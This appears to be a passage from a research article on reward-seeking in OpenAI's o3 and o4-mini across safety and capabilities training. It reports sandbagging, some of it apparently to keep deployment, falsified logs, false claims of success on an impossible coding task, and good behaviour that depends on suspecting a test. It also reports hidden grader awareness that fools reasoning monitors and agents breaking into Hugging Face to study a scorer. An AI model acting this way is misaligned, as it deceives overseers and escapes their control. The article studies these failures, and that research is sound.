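| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

The coding task gives the model a software issue that is impossible to resolve, and the researchers check whether it submits a change and falsely claims success. At the late checkpoint, o3 sometimes reasoned about whether hidden tests would detect its workaround for the requirements. Safety training left metagaming almost unchanged in this task.

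In the sandbagging test, metagaming more than doubled, and the model deliberately underperformed in 10.8 percent of samples, up from 1.7 percent. The released model continued to sandbag under many variations of the scenario, so Schoen and Nitishinskaya believe it did so at least partly to avoid losing deployment or capabilities. Other researchers think the model may have been confused about what the task required.

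The reasons for misbehaviour may also have changed. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the late checkpoint often convinced itself to misbehave because it thought the developers wanted to see whether it was cunning enough. A model that sandbags for this reason is trying to please a grader, but a model that sandbags to stay in deployment may be protecting something else. If o3 moved from the first motive to the second, safety training would have coincided with a shift to a more worrying one. But o3's reasoning was so long and convoluted that its motive is hard to identify at either stage.

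The comparison covers everything OpenAI did to the model between the late checkpoint and release, so safety training may not fully explain each change. The researchers also had technical reasons for choosing the environments they studied closely, so an average across those environments would have no particular meaning.

### Why the log result fits both removal and masking

In the log test, the model has to record measurements that exceed a required limit, while its instructions strongly emphasize a goal that an honest record would threaten. The late checkpoint took misaligned actions in 95.2 percent of samples, compared with 0.7 percent for the released model. Stated metagaming also nearly disappeared.

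Safety training may have removed the reward-seeking motive, so that a grader's likely opinion of a false record no longer influences the model. Or the model may have learned only that graders penalise false records, or that it shouldn't write about graders. In each case it would behave equally well and mention graders equally rarely. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet distinguish these possibilities and are working on methods that could.

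Before safety training, at least 40 percent of samples contained misaligned actions without any stated metagaming, so the model didn't need to reason openly about graders to misbehave. Its instructions may have been enough to cause the misbehavior. Much of the improvement could therefore come from learning not to follow such instructions, which is valuable but different from losing interest in reward. After release, at least 96 percent of samples contained neither misaligned actions nor stated metagaming. If the model was honest only because it suspected a test, it almost never stated that suspicion in its written reasoning.

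In the other two tests, the released o3 still wrote about graders or oversight in more than half of the samples, which is evidence against it having learned to hide metagaming everywhere. It might have learned to hide it only in situations like the log test, perhaps because safety training included similar ones. But safety training could instead have removed metagaming only in those situations. For example, the model might have learned to value accurate records while continuing to game coding tasks.

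The reasoning could also have disappeared because the model no longer needed it. Schoen has described another set of about 100 test cases, in which a user explicitly permits something that would otherwise be worrying, such as deleting a folder. The late checkpoint reasoned extensively about grading in only one of them, where the user wanted a convincing phishing email for a training course and it was much less clear what a well-behaved model should do. If o3 metagames mainly when it is unsure what its graders want, clearly teaching it never to falsify records would end the metagaming in the log test without changing its motive. A reward-seeker doesn't need to deliberate about an answer it already knows, so the motive would be masked without the model trying to hide it.

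### The odd-or-even environment

The log test combines instructions, social pressure and the threat of penalties, so it is hard to tell which of them the model was responding to. The odd-or-even environment, in which the model is given a hint that it will be rewarded for disobeying a simple instruction, removes most of this ambiguity.

o3 often correctly identified an alignment test, reasoned at length, and then misbehaved anyway. This didn't fit the researchers' first two ideas, that o3 was trying to determine whether someone was testing its alignment or whether the scenario was real. After those ideas failed, they built this environment, which has no story that could be real or fake.

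The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the model followed the hint, which the researchers call gaming. But the late checkpoint gamed more than the early checkpoint and the production model across all the paraphrases they tried.

The model might have been following the hint just because it stood out, so the researchers changed the name of the reward field. Over the course of RL, the model increasingly exploited the hint when the field had a name such as "score" or "grade", but it didn't exploit the hint when the name was something like "cost" or "loss". It was apparently responding to what the hint meant.

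In another variation, the prompt stated what percentage of responses had to undergo a check for compliance with the user's instructions. This affected the model somewhat, but it sometimes gamed the task even when a check was almost certain. A simple calculation shows why this is hard to interpret. If following the hint earns 1 point, obeying earns nothing, and a failed check costs c points, then at an audit rate a gaming earns

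1 − a·c

At an audit rate of 99 percent, a model still gains on average from gaming unless a failed check deducts more than about 1.01 points. The notice mentioned no penalty. A model that ignored it may have expected little penalty for failing, or may not have believed the audit was real.

The researchers think the environment measures which interpretation of an ambiguous prompt a model tends to adopt, and how this changes between checkpoints. The production model may have gamed less because its reward-seeking motive was weaker, or because it had learned that a conspicuous reward hint is probably a trap.

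### Whether o3 improved for the right reasons

Schoen disagreed about this with another participant in the discussion under the post, who thought that o3 had improved "for mostly the right reasons" and not by getting better at avoiding detection. OpenAI probably hadn't trained the model only on environments like the odd-or-even task, so its better behaviour there must have carried over from other training. Known methods, such as inoculation prompting, can also reduce this kind of hacking without teaching the model to spot traps.

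Schoen accepted that safety training might have worked mostly for the right reasons, but said the tendency was "definitely not completely undone". Production o3 still hacks rewards, and some of its good behaviour depends on noticing that it is in an alignment test. He was confident that this awareness also explains much of its restraint in the odd-or-even task, because the model discusses being tested explicitly and at length. He hadn't yet run an experiment to check whether those passages affect its answer.

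Apollo Research found that o3's honesty sometimes depended on whether it thought it was being observed. The researchers asked o3 to grade a transcript in which it had sandbagged, and told it that it would not be deployed if anyone discovered the sandbagging. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it correctly inferred that it was being tested for alignment. In rare cases, it believed the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and deliberately reported that the transcript contained no sandbagging. A good score on this test therefore includes some honest answers that o3 would not have given if it had thought it was unobserved.

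Even if o3's good behaviour carried over from other training, that doesn't settle the dispute, because suspicion of being tested can carry over too. If o3 learned from safety training that obedience earns reward in anything resembling a test, it would also obey in an unfamiliar test. The odd-or-even task looks so much like a test that both sides should expect good behaviour there.

The other participant conceded that o3 wasn't the most encouraging example, and considered it an open question how far developers can address the causes of the problem rather than its symptoms. Schoen is concerned with whether any of the problem remains, because what remains is harder to detect and models become more capable while developers try out fixes. Suppose a model puts the grader's preferences above its instructions in 50 percent of tasks and states this in its reasoning every time. After safety training,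 it does this in 5 percent of tasks and never states it. Training has removed 90 percent of the behaviour, but a developer who relies on the model's stated reasoning would conclude that it had removed all of it.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* similarly warns that a model could get perfect scores in anti-scheming training by behaving well whenever it expects scrutiny. The same could happen with training against reward-seeking, although a model that seeks reward for its own sake has no hidden plan to protect.

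There was also disagreement about whether o3's motive is of this simpler kind. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models mostly want to please the grader and have no ulterior motive. The commenter who defended o3's improvement held a similar view of o3, arguing that a schemer would probably avoid such blatant gaming. Schoen replied that this degree of misbehaviour wouldn't delay a real deployment or lead to heavy retraining, and that a model could correctly work this out. If he is right, developers who want to learn something from blatant hacks would have to attach real consequences to them, for example by delaying the release of models that use them. But a model that learned of this policy would have a reason to hide its hacks.

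### More capabilities training after safety training

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research have some evidence of what happens when capabilities training resumes after safety training. They gave the reasoning model o4-mini anti-scheming training, which taught it to reason from a written set of principles, and then trained it further on capabilities tasks. In the sandbagging test, the model deliberately underperformed in none of 600 samples before the extra capabilities training and in 14 of 600 after it.

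This is only 2.3 percent, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two versions were equally likely to sandbag and the samples were independent, the probability of all 14 cases coming from the later version would be less than 1 in 16,000. None of the 14 samples mentioned the written principles. In many of them, the model tried to work out the purpose of the evaluation, decided that the developers wanted a low score, and deliberately scored low.

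The researchers called this "reward process sycophancy", meaning that the model reasons about how an evaluation scores it and adapts its actions to get a good result. In the sandbagging test, such reasoning became about 12 percentage points more common after the extra capabilities training. The average increase across all the tests was smaller but statistically significant. The researchers left this analysis out of their final paper because they hadn't had time to check it thoroughly, and they thought it probably explained only part of the sandbagging. Schoen and Nitishinskaya mention a similar increase after extra capabilities training, but they haven't investigated it in depth either.

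The version with only safety training already showed some of this reasoning. In a survey about how much power it would like to have, it wrote that the researchers would score its answers for power-seeking and that it wanted to pass, so it would probably choose the options that gave it the least power. It did choose the safe answers. The later capabilities training may therefore have strengthened reasoning that safety training had left in place.

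The experiment compares o4-mini before and after one more round of capabilities training. It doesn't show whether early safety training offers protection, because o4-mini had already been through capabilities-focused RL before its anti-scheming training. Testing whether good motives last if they form first would require starting safety training before the model had learned to reason about its graders. The result still matters for developers who keep updating released models, because a model that passed its safety tests may not pass them after another round of coding tasks.

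In the sandbagging test, o4-mini reasoned about scores more often after capabilities training. Metagaming in o3 also became more common in that test between the late RL checkpoint and release, a period that included safety training. The researchers used different measures for the two models, so the sizes of the increases aren't comparable. These results also don't fit neatly with the view that the latest stage of training determines how much a model thinks about its graders. If safety training simply suppressed such reasoning and capabilities training brought it back, it should have become less common in o3.

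### Grader awareness in later models

Stated metagaming has also increased in more recent RL runs at OpenAI, but it seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI flagged and manually confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns in another sample, which came from a different model. The model did not recognise that it was in deployment in any of the confirmed cases. Schoen suspects that these figures underestimate the rate for o3, because the samples are recent and traffic from o3's time would probably have contained more metagaming.

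The low rates don't show that safety training removed the tendency. Most conversations probably do little to prompt reasoning about a grader, whereas the researchers designed the alignment tests to create conflicts. Even at 0.03 percent, a million ChatGPT turns would contain about 300 cases.

Masking is only possible if a model can take its grader into account without writing about it. Anthropic's findings suggest that later models can. Claude Opus 4.8 was sometimes aware of its grader without mentioning it, and Claude Fable 5 relied on its internal representation of the grader to earn some of its reward. Capabilities training may therefore preserve unstated awareness of graders for the same reason it preserves stated awareness. If safety training only teaches a model not to mention graders, the model can still earn reward by taking them into account. But the findings come from training,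 so they don't show how much of this awareness remains in the released models.

An interest in scoring can also affect what agents do. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently in large part to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a milder and more common problem, in which models try to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. It attributes much of this to a mixture of habits that worked well in training and only part of it to a single wish to look successful, and it doesn't regard the behaviour as intentional sabotage. If this is right, late safety training would have to change many separate habits, and might change some but not others. That could explain why o3's three tests gave very different results, but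 so could a single motive that the model expresses only when it is unsure what its graders want.
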